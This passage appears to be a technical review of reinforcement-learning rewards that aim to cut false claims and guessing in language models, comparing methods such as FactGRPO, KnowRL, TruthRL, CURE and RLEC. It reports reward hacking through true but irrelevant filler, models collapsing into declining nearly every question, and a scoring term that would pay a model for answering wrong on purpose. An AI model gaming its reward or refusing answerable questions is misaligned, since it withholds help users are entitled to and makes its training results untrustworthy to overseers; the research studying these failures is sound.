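Rewarding only answers in which the checker finds no errors reverses the effect of length, so shorter answers do better. If each claim has an independent 90 percent chance of being right and the checker catches every error, an answer with 10 claims earns the reward 35 percent of the time and one with 20 claims only 12 percent. A second term in the objective penalizes the model for moving away from its original behavior. When this penalty was too weak, the model learned to write short, uninformative answers.

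With a suitable penalty, the binary reward cut the share of false claims in long answers by Qwen3-8B from 61.9 to 37.5 percent, compared with 40.6 percent when the reward was the share of true claims. The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of true claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, while the number of false ones fell from about 21 to 5. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, the binary reward lowered the score only from 54.7 to 53.9, while rewarding the share of true claims lowered it to 42.2.

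That last comparison may be a little unfair. Chen, Asai and colleagues had a rule to stop training when any general benchmark fell by more than 10 percent, but the rival model's AlpacaEval score fell by 23 percent. They either did not apply the rule to that model or checked the scores too rarely.

The binary reward is no better than a count at separating harmless errors from dangerous ones. If an answer contains a wrong middle name, correcting a lethal dose elsewhere in it does not raise the reward. An invented claim also carries no penalty if none of the retrieved documents contradicts it.

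### An independent reproduction

Amatya and colleagues rebuilt FLAME, FactAlign and FactGRPO, along with two methods for short answers, KnowRL and FAITH. KnowRL checks facts in the model's reasoning and gives some credit for declining to answer. FAITH estimates whether the model knows the answer, writes the estimate into the prompt and uses it to adjust the reward. They first tested each method in a setup as close to the original as the published code and data allowed.

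| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, biography precision against ordinary training | +5.6 points | +2.6 points |
| FLAME, preferred to ordinary training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, F1 after retraining | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| KnowRL, SimpleQA score | 1.92 to 4.56 | 2.00 to 5.71 |
| FactGRPO, biography precision | 25.9% to 47.1% | 35.8% to 36.9% |
| FAITH, average precision | +1.2 points | +0.3 points |

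Amatya and colleagues did not fully reproduce any method's results. FLAME made biographies more accurate, but its answers became less helpful. The released FactAlign model was 2.7 points better than its starting point and made 19 percent fewer unsupported claims. The version they retrained got worse, probably because they left out general training data that the original had used. FactAlign's developers had also found a small loss when they tested it without those data.

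KnowRL's score on SimpleQA, a set of difficult short questions, more than doubled even though its number of correct answers fell from nine to two. The score is the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly, and the released model refused to answer 93 percent of 500 questions, up from 10 percent. It got two of its 35 attempts right, for a score of 5.7 percent.

In the second round, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with each of the five methods and compared the results on four test sets. These include Alpaca-Fact, which contains general requests that need factual answers, and TruthfulQA, which contains short questions that invite common misconceptions. All figures are percentages.

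| Method | Precision, biographies | Precision, Alpaca-Fact | Correct, SimpleQA | Correct, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 35.1 | 61.8 | 3.4 | 41.6 |
| FLAME | 33.8 | 62.1 | 3.2 | 42.4 |
| FactAlign | 34.3 | 59.8 | 3.2 | 43.5 |
| KnowRL | 28.1 | 58.2 | 3.2 | 40.3 |
| FactGRPO | 34.2 | 62.4 | 5.2 | 23.1 |
| FAITH | 37.4 | 10.1 | 4.9 | 17.0 |

None of the five was significantly better than the untrained model overall. The only two statistically significant gains were on biographies, measured after Amatya and colleagues removed claims that did not answer the question. FAITH's precision rose from 28.3 to 37.2 percent, but only because its biographies were about three words long and contained 0.4 true claims on average. FactGRPO's F1 score rose from 0.325 to 0.342, but this gain was no longer significant when the researchers raised the number of claims needed for full recall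 from 20 to 23.

FactGRPO also changed how often the model attempted an answer. On SimpleQA, it declined 41 percent of questions instead of 81 percent, so its wrong answers rose from 15 to 53 percent of all questions. On TruthfulQA, it declined more often, and its wrong answers fell from 48 to 40 percent. The reward probably caused neither change, because both were already present after the fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning. In the other methods with a separate fine-tuning stage, that stage also set the length and style of the answers, and the later stage added almost nothing.

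### Filler and faulty checks

Amatya and colleagues found filler, meaning true claims that do not help answer the question, in 36 percent of FactGRPO's biographies. An early version had no information about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, so it wrote about what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The precision term gave this answer 0.93 out of 1.

Amatya and colleagues describe this as reward hacking. The example shows that a model could exploit the reward, but it is weak evidence that this model learned to do so. Among the methods that produced long answers, 36 to 46 percent of biographies contained filler, and FactGRPO was at the bottom of that range. Its average reward also rose only from 0.704 to 0.718 during training.

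Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact for all methods with long answers. The true effect is probably smaller. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 300 claims and found that only 55 percent of those the program had removed as irrelevant were actually irrelevant, counting only claims on which both agreed.

The same check found that VeriScore was right about 97 percent of the claims it accepted but only 65 percent of those it rejected. Checking the biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points, a much larger effect than any of the training methods had, and changed the methods' ranking.

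### How much the reproduction proves

The main limitation is the amount of training. FactGRPO ran for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published number, and training changed only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Its reward barely moved, so the result is weak evidence of what full training would do. Other methods also got less training than in their original papers, and each method had only one run on one model.

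The common test also departed from FLAME's main recommendation. Llama 2 70B had written some of the fine-tuning answers, so the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did not learn from its own answers to factual questions. A version that followed FLAME fully might have done better.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, and Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, also trained or tested models with a reward for true claims, as a baseline for their own methods. The table includes their results. The two rows for Luo and colleagues show F1 scores, and the other rows show the percentage of true claims.

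| Who tested the reward, and on what | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, six test sets | 45.0 | 68.1 |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, two test sets | 38.1 | 59.4 |
| Luo and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, five test sets | 61.5 | 68.0 |
| Luo and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, five test sets | 65.6 | 65.2 |
| Liu and Wang, biographies | 45.7 | 47.1 |
| Amatya and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, biographies | 35.1 | 34.2 |

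The gains range from more than 20 points to nothing. Luo and colleagues found almost the same pattern for the binary reward, which raised Llama 3.1 8B's score to 68.1 and left Qwen3-8B's at 65.8. Two teams measured large effects, so the rewards can evidently reduce false claims, but how well they work depends on the model, the training budget and details that the papers do not fully explain.

### Paying for what an answer should contain

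Precision does not fall when an answer leaves out something important, and a missing warning can do as much harm as a false statement. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a rubric listing the points that a good answer to a particular question should cover. Two language models draft the rubric, and a third merges the drafts and divides the points into required and optional.

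Covering the required points earns up to 0.8, in proportion to how many the answer covers. Optional points can add up to 0.2, but only once the answer has covered every required one. With four required and two optional points, an answer that covers three required points and both optional ones scores 0.6. One that covers all four required points and one optional point scores 0.9. If $C$ is this coverage, the reward is

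$$R=0.5\,G+0.4\,C+0.1\,B$$

$G$ is 1 if every factual sentence has support and 0 otherwise, and $B$ is again 1 if a language model rates the answer above the original model's. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B.

| Reward | Answers with every sentence supported | Coverage | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
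| Coverage only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| All three terms | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |

Rewarding only support made the answers shorter and less complete, while rewarding only coverage made them much less reliable. Rewarding both improved both measures over the original model, but produced far fewer fully supported answers than rewarding support alone. On a second model, with 8 billion parameters, an equal mix of support and coverage did better, raising fully supported answers from 20.6 to 49.9 percent and coverage from 0.364 to 0.457. Rewarding support alone raised fully supported answers to 51.2 percent but cut coverage to 0.163.

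Points are required if they matter most to a complete answer, whether or not omitting them would cause harm. If there are five required points and no optional ones, leaving out any one of them loses 0.064 of the total reward, even if it is a safety warning. The first unsupported sentence reduces the reward by 0.5 and later ones don't reduce it further through $G$, so once an answer contains one such sentence, there is little penalty for adding another, even a dangerous one.

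Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, built their checklists from the model's own knowledge. They sampled eight answers to each question from the model before training, kept the claims that Wikipedia supported and removed unimportant ones. One part of the reward is the share of this list that a new answer gets right. Another is the share it gets right among the items it either gets right or contradicts. If an answer gets six of ten facts right, contradicts two and omits two, these scores are 0.6 and 0.75. They report a better balance of precision and recall than with a reward based on precision alone. But a warning that appeared in none of the eight sampled answers can't be on the list, so omitting it doesn't change either score.

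### Leaving out claims that the model doubts

Two other methods from 2026 teach models to estimate the reliability of what they write. Luo and colleagues take the reasoning that a model writes before its answer and label each step as reliable or unreliable, depending on the share of its claims that web searches support. GPT-5 then revises the final answer to use only the reliable steps, and the model is trained with ordinary fine-tuning to produce both the labels and the revised answer.

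This raised the F1 score of Llama 3.1 8B from 61.5 to 71.8 and that of Qwen3-8B from 65.6 to 69.1, more than either reward did in the same tests. GPT-5's revisions may explain part of the gain, since the models trained with the rewards did not learn from those revisions. The labels also give every claim in a step equal weight. A step with nine true claims and one wrong dose scores 0.9, so it could easily count as reliable.

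Liu and Wang's method, CURE, attaches a confidence to every claim. After training these estimates, they apply the reward

$$R=\sum_k (z_k-0.6)$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if claim $k$ is true and 0 if not. A true claim earns 0.4 and a false one loses 0.6, so adding a claim pays only if its chance of being true is above 60 percent. Unlike in FactGRPO, this threshold does not depend on the rest of the answer. The program that writes the final answer can also drop claims whose confidence is below a chosen level.

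On biographies, the share of true claims rose from 45.7 to 65.9 percent, and on a second test set, LongFact, it rose from 74.5 to 90.2 percent. Most of the increase on biographies came from training the confidence estimates, which raised the share from 49.2 to 64.7 percent. The reward for true claims then added only 1.2 points. This supports Elkan's approach of learning the probabilities first and then deciding how to use them. A user could require more confidence for a dose than for a middle name without retraining the model. However, the estimates need improvement, since on biographies they matched the actual error rates less well than the original model's did.

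### Sending the reward to the right words

A single reward for a long answer encourages or discourages all of its words together, including false claims in an answer that is mostly right. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces each claim back to the words that express it and adjusts the training signal for those words. It also estimates whether the checker's verdict on a claim is trustworthy by removing the most relevant sentence from the evidence and checking the claim again. If the verdict hardly changes, it probably did not depend on the evidence.

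Let $A$ be the signal for the whole answer, positive if the answer is better than the average for that question. Let $r$ be the checker's verdict, from −1 for no support to 1 for full support, and $\Delta$ the size of the change in $r$ when the sentence is missing. The words of the claim then receive the signal

$$\bar A=(1-w)A+w\,r\,|A|,\qquad w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\Delta-0.16)/0.2}}$$

The table applies this to two false claims in an answer with $A=1$. The verdicts are invented.

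| False claim | $r$ | $\Delta$ | $w$ | Signal for its words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence contradicts it | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.96 | −0.73 |
| The evidence does not mention it | −0.9 | 0 | 0.31 | +0.41 |

Training discourages the first claim, as intended, but encourages the second, though less than it encourages the rest of the answer. Removing evidence can't change the verdict on a claim that the evidence never mentioned, so the method treats the verdict as unreliable. PRISM has a similar problem, because its second gate exempts claims with no support. These two methods may therefore correct pure inventions less than any other kind of error.

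Xie and colleagues tested two models with 3 billion parameters on four sets of factual questions. FARCA's average score was 1.75 points higher than the best rival factuality method's on one model and 2.21 points higher on the other.

These comparisons may overstate the benefit of directing the signal. FARCA also scored 63.2 percent on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, while the same model trained only on mathematics scored 54.8 percent. Training on mathematics problems used standard reinforcement learning with no factual signal, so FARCA's runs probably had some other advantage. Versions of FARCA without one of its main components kept most of the lead in mathematics, which makes them a better comparison. Removing either the link between claims and words or the reliability weight lowered the average factual score by just under one point.

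### Adding harm to the count

FARCA's weights depend on how much the checker can be trusted, and the weights in the rubric rewards depend on what a complete answer needs. None of the methods above weights claims by the harm they would cause if false, and none of their tests counts dangerous claims separately. Many of the results come from biographies, where a typical error is a wrong date or job title.

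Suppose a harm-weighted version gives the dose a weight of 20 and each of an answer's 19 other claims a weight of 1, for a total of 39. The weighted precision would be 38/39 = 0.97 if only a middle name were false, and 19/39 = 0.49 if only the dose were false. An answer that left out the dose would get a perfect score if its other claims were true, so the reward would also need a rubric that requires the answer to include either the dose or an admission that the model is unsure of it.

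CURE's reward could instead use a different threshold for each claim. If the threshold for doses were 0.95 rather than 0.6, a correct dose would add 0.05 to the reward and an incorrect one would subtract 0.95. Stating a dose would then raise the expected reward only if the dose had more than a 95 percent chance of being correct.

Both versions would magnify the checker's mistakes along with the model's. In the sample Amatya and colleagues examined, about a third of the claims VeriScore rejected were in fact supported. If the checker rejected a true warning about an overdose, a weight of 20 would make the model learn to omit that warning much faster than it would learn to omit a middle name.

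## Penalizing wrong answers more than silence

CURE's reward makes a claim worth stating only if it is likely enough to be true. Questions with one short answer allow a simpler version of this idea. The model either answers or says that it doesn't know, and the objective penalizes a wrong answer more than no answer. This is the simplest kind of outcome-based penalty, since the only outcomes are correct, wrong and declined.

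### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame much of hallucination on tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time. Under right-or-wrong grading, guessing is the best strategy, because a random date earns 1/365 of a point on average and "I don't know" earns nothing.

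They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ with each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If $q$ is the chance that the model's answer is right, the expected score for answering is

$$q-(1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

This expected score is above zero, the score for declining, only when $q$ is greater than $t$. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50 percent, 3 for 75 percent and 9 for 90 percent. (The paper prints 2 for 75 percent, but its formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues meant this scoring rule as a way to grade tests, but the scores can also serve as rewards in training.

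### KnowRL's two-thirds threshold

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. An answer with probability $q$ of being correct has an expected reward of $2q-(1-q)=3q-1$, which is more than the 1 point for declining only if $q$ is above two thirds. Subtracting 1 from all three rewards gives +1, 0 and −2 without changing this threshold, so KnowRL in effect uses a penalty of 2 for wrong answers.

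The full reward also gives points for correct formatting and for the share of facts in the model's reasoning that a knowledge base supports. Ren and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 300 questions from SimpleQA. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5 | 234 | 61 |
| KnowRL | 5 | 173 | 122 |
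| KnowRL without the fact reward | 6 | 182 | 112 |
| KnowRL without the reward for the answer | 6 | 242 | 52 |
| KnowRL with −1 for declining | 3 | 236 | 61 |

KnowRL replaced 61 wrong answers with refusals but added no correct answers. The benefit came mostly from rewarding refusals more than wrong answers. Removing the fact reward had little effect, while penalizing refusals as much as wrong answers eliminated the benefit.

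Ren and colleagues also report the share of attempted questions that the model answered correctly. This measure improved misleadingly in the reproduction by Amatya and colleagues. It rose from 2.1 to 2.8 percent because it leaves out refusals, although the model still got only five questions right.

### What TruthRL gives up

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. With these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the model has more than a 50 percent chance of being right. Their control used the same training but also gave −1 for declining. The table shows percentages for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four sets of questions.

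| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory, before training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| From memory, control | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| From memory, TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| With retrieved documents, before training | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| With retrieved documents, control | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| With retrieved documents, TruthRL | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

This comparison is unusually clear because only the reward for declining differs between TruthRL and the control. Across this model and a similar one from the Qwen family, TruthRL gave 29 to 58 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the control, and 6 to 10 fewer correct ones. It also declined mostly when an answer was likely to be wrong. On a set of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, TruthRL declined 84.5 percent, while the control got nearly all of them wrong.

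Wei and colleagues then varied the reward for declining to answer. The next table shows their results with retrieved documents on CRAG, the benchmark they trained on.

| Reward for declining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

They prefer a reward of 0, which gives the largest difference between correct and wrong answers. But that difference treats one error as canceling one correct answer, the same trade-off that a reward of 0 builds into training. The best reward depends on how heavily errors are weighted. If each error subtracted three points instead of one, the totals would be −23.0, −1.6 and +3.1, and a reward of +0.5 would be best.

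Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used a much milder scheme, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. Under this scheme, answering has a higher expected reward than declining whenever the chance of being right is above 10 percent. In their preferred version, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers on SimpleQA still fell from 70.6 to 13.0 percent of questions, while correct answers fell from 2.7 to 1.8 percent. Only 12 percent of the answers it still gave were right, which is consistent with the 10 percent threshold. They also trained the model on unanswerable mathematics problems and long answers, so the reward for declining may not explain all of the drop in wrong answers.

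On TriviaQA, which has easier questions, the same model's correct answers rose from 33.7 to 45.4 percent and its wrong answers fell from 65.9 to 28.9 percent. A second model's errors fell sharply in the first 40 training steps, before its correct answers rose much. Models seem to learn to decline faster than they learn to answer correctly, which can become a problem.

### When a model stops answering

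Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 3, and declining to answer earns 0. A model is right 90 percent of the time on half of its training questions and 20 percent of the time on the other half. Answering earns an average of 0.6 on an easy question and −2.2 on a hard one, so the best policy is to answer only the easy questions, which averages 0.3 over the whole set. But if the model can't yet tell the two groups apart, answering everything averages −0.8, and training pushes it toward declining everything. Its reward rises toward 0 as it does so, which looks like progress.

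*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains why the model may then get stuck. If it answers with probability $a$, the reward changes its tendency to answer in proportion to $a(1-a)$. This factor is 0.25 when $a$ is 0.5 and about 0.001 when $a$ is 0.001, because a model that rarely answers is rarely rewarded for a right answer. The paper also shows that the same factor shrinks the corrective pull of the usual penalty for moving away from the model's original behavior.

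They tested this on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 500 questions that it answered correctly 94 to 97 percent of the time when it had to answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard training questions, the median stayed at 1.000, which showed that training on the hard questions had made the model decline the easy ones. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering collapsed just as quickly and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

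Che and colleagues had deliberately chosen a mixture of questions on which answering everything loses points. The model also had to choose between answering and declining with its first token, and they did not test refusals in free text. TruthRL may have avoided collapse because its penalty was only 1 and its training questions were easier. When given documents, Llama already got more CRAG questions right than wrong before this training. But collapse can also happen in less artificial conditions. In the KnowRL reproduction, four runs with other training settings ended with the model declining about 97 percent or more of the questions.

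Several methods try to prevent this by making unnecessary refusals less attractive:

- *Abstain-R1* (2026) penalizes declining a question that has an answer. Without this penalty, accuracy on answerable questions dropped sharply, and a penalty of 1 worked better than 0.5.
- *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains models that search for information, for which declining is much less work than searching several times. It pays less for declining questions that an earlier version of the model could often answer, and adjusts the reward further if the model starts to collapse.
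- *TIAR* (2026) sets the reward for declining at 1 if all of the model's attempts at a question fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. With TruthRL's rewards for answers, answering still pays only above 50 percent, but the incentive on either side of that threshold is stronger.

Che and colleagues recommend a more radical change, which is not to let the model decline during training at all. It answers every question and reports a confidence $c$, and the reward is

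$$2Y+1-(Y-c)^2$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is a proper scoring rule, so reporting the true probability is best. The term $2Y$ is necessary because the squared term alone would reward a model for getting hard questions wrong on purpose. With a 30 percent chance of being right, an honest report earns 0.79 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 1.

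After training, a program discards answers whose confidence falls below a threshold set by the user, as in Elkan's approach. For the small model, the share of questions above the threshold rose from 47 percent to about 80 percent, and accuracy rose from 43 to 69 percent. A small classifier estimated confidence from the model's internal state, so it remains unclear whether the method would work as well with confidence stated in words.

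### Telling the model the stakes

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests different penalties for different levels of risk, such as 100 for medical diagnosis and 1 for homework help, which correspond to confidence thresholds of 99 and 50 percent. But each penalty requires a separate model, so Elkan's objection to fixed costs applies here too.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried to train one model for all thresholds. Each training question came with a random threshold in the prompt and the matching penalty in the reward. The attempt failed because the model declined about as often and made about as many errors regardless of the threshold in the prompt.

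*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) found a likely reason in GRPO, an algorithm that subtracts the average reward for a question from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation. Suppose the model gives one wrong answer and declines three times, earning the same reward each time it declines. The division cancels out the size of the penalty, so the wrong answer ends up with the same score whether the penalty is large or small.

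| Penalty | Signal for the wrong answer after subtraction | After division |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.75 | −1.73 |
| 9 | −6.75 | −1.73 |

After the division, penalties of 1 and 9 have different effects only if the sample contains correct answers, wrong answers and refusals, which was rare in practice. Che and colleagues found a related distortion, in which every penalty acts like a penalty of 1 when answers are rare. With a penalty of 4.5, the model should answer only when it is at least 82 percent confident, but it learns to answer whenever its chance of being correct is above 50 percent.

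RLEC, a method from He and colleagues, leaves out the division. It also gradually scales down the rewards for high thresholds so that their large penalties don't dominate training. This scaling doesn't change the best choice. By the end, a threshold of 90 percent gives +0.1 for a correct answer and −0.9 for a wrong one.

This worked at least partly. When the stated threshold rose from 10 to 90 percent, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model declined about 49 percent of questions instead of 19 percent. Its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68 to 81 percent, still below the stated 90 percent. For every 100 questions, the model gave roughly 16 fewer wrong answers and 14 fewer correct ones. Losing that many correct answers to avoid the wrong ones would be well worthwhile for questions about doses, but not for trivia.

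The control is much weaker on questions that test factual knowledge. On SimpleQA-Verified, a larger model with 30 billion parameters fell short of the requested accuracy by 36.8 percentage points on average, compared with 37.2 after ordinary reinforcement learning. It declined more often, but the answers it still gave were hardly more reliable. A model can respond to the stakes only if it can tell which of its answers are doubtful. On two of the three mathematics tests, there was no shortfall.

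He and colleagues also compared RLEC with RLCR, which trains a model to report its confidence and leaves the threshold to a separate program. On a combined score over all thresholds, RLCR did better with the smaller model (0.235 against 0.214) and RLEC with the larger one (0.261 against 0.236).

### How often leading models guess

AA-Omniscience, a factual knowledge test from the firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. The rate is its wrong answers divided by the number of questions it did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis published the first figure in November 2026, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, and the others in October, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*.

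| Model | Guessing rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

If a model knew half of the answers, a rate of 59 percent would mean about 30 wrong answers per 100 questions, and a rate of 4 percent would mean two. The rate can be misleading on its own, because a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0 percent.

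These figures don't show which training objective produced the differences, because the models also differ in their knowledge, in how well they recognize its limits and in how much effort they spend on a question. But the objective alone could produce gaps this large. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, Llama's guessing rate from memory, calculated the same way, was 78 percent before training, 100 percent in the control and 30 percent with TruthRL.

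Strong models may also collapse into declining every question. Che and colleagues cite 2025 results in which at least 33 of the more than 36 models tested on AA-Omniscience gave more wrong answers than right ones. If developers trained such a model on similar questions with a penalty of 1, declining every question would improve its initial score.

### One price for every error

In Wei and colleagues' experiment, raising the threshold from 50 to 75 percent eliminated 3.6 wrong answers and 6.1 correct ones per 100 questions. That trade is well worth making for questions about drug doses, but for questions about film release dates, users lose more than they gain. A single penalty applies the same trade to both, so a developer who wants a model to be cautious about doses also gets one that needlessly declines to answer questions about films.

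Stating the threshold with each question would allow a higher threshold for questions about doses, much as separate thresholds for each claim would in CURE. A person or program would have to identify the dangerous questions. RLEC also trained only on thresholds up to 90 percent and tested higher ones, up to 95 percent, only on mathematics.

Even then, all wrong answers to the same question receive the same penalty. Suppose the maximum daily dose of a painkiller is 4 grams. One model gives a probability of 70 percent to "4 grams" and 30 percent to "3 grams", and another gives 70 percent to "4 grams" and 30 percent to "40 grams". With a confidence threshold of 50 percent both should answer, and with 75 percent both should decline. A penalty based on the consequences of each wrong answer could lead the first model to answer and the second to decline. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their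 scheme does not distinguish errors of different magnitudes. They write that the ideal penalty might reflect real-world harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users.

The experiments also can't show whether harmful errors fell as much as trivial ones, because the researchers counted all wrong answers together. A model trained this way declines when it is unsure, whatever the subject, so it will still give wrong answers it is confident in, such as an incorrect drug dose.

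Silence isn't always free, either. Someone who asks what to do after an overdose may lose time if the model declines to answer. If declining costs $s$ and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$, answering pays when

$$q>\frac{\lambda-s}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=3$, a penalty of 1 for silence lowers the confidence threshold for answering from 75 to 50 percent. Abstain-R1 penalizes silence on answerable questions, but the penalty is the same whether the user needed a film title or an antidote.
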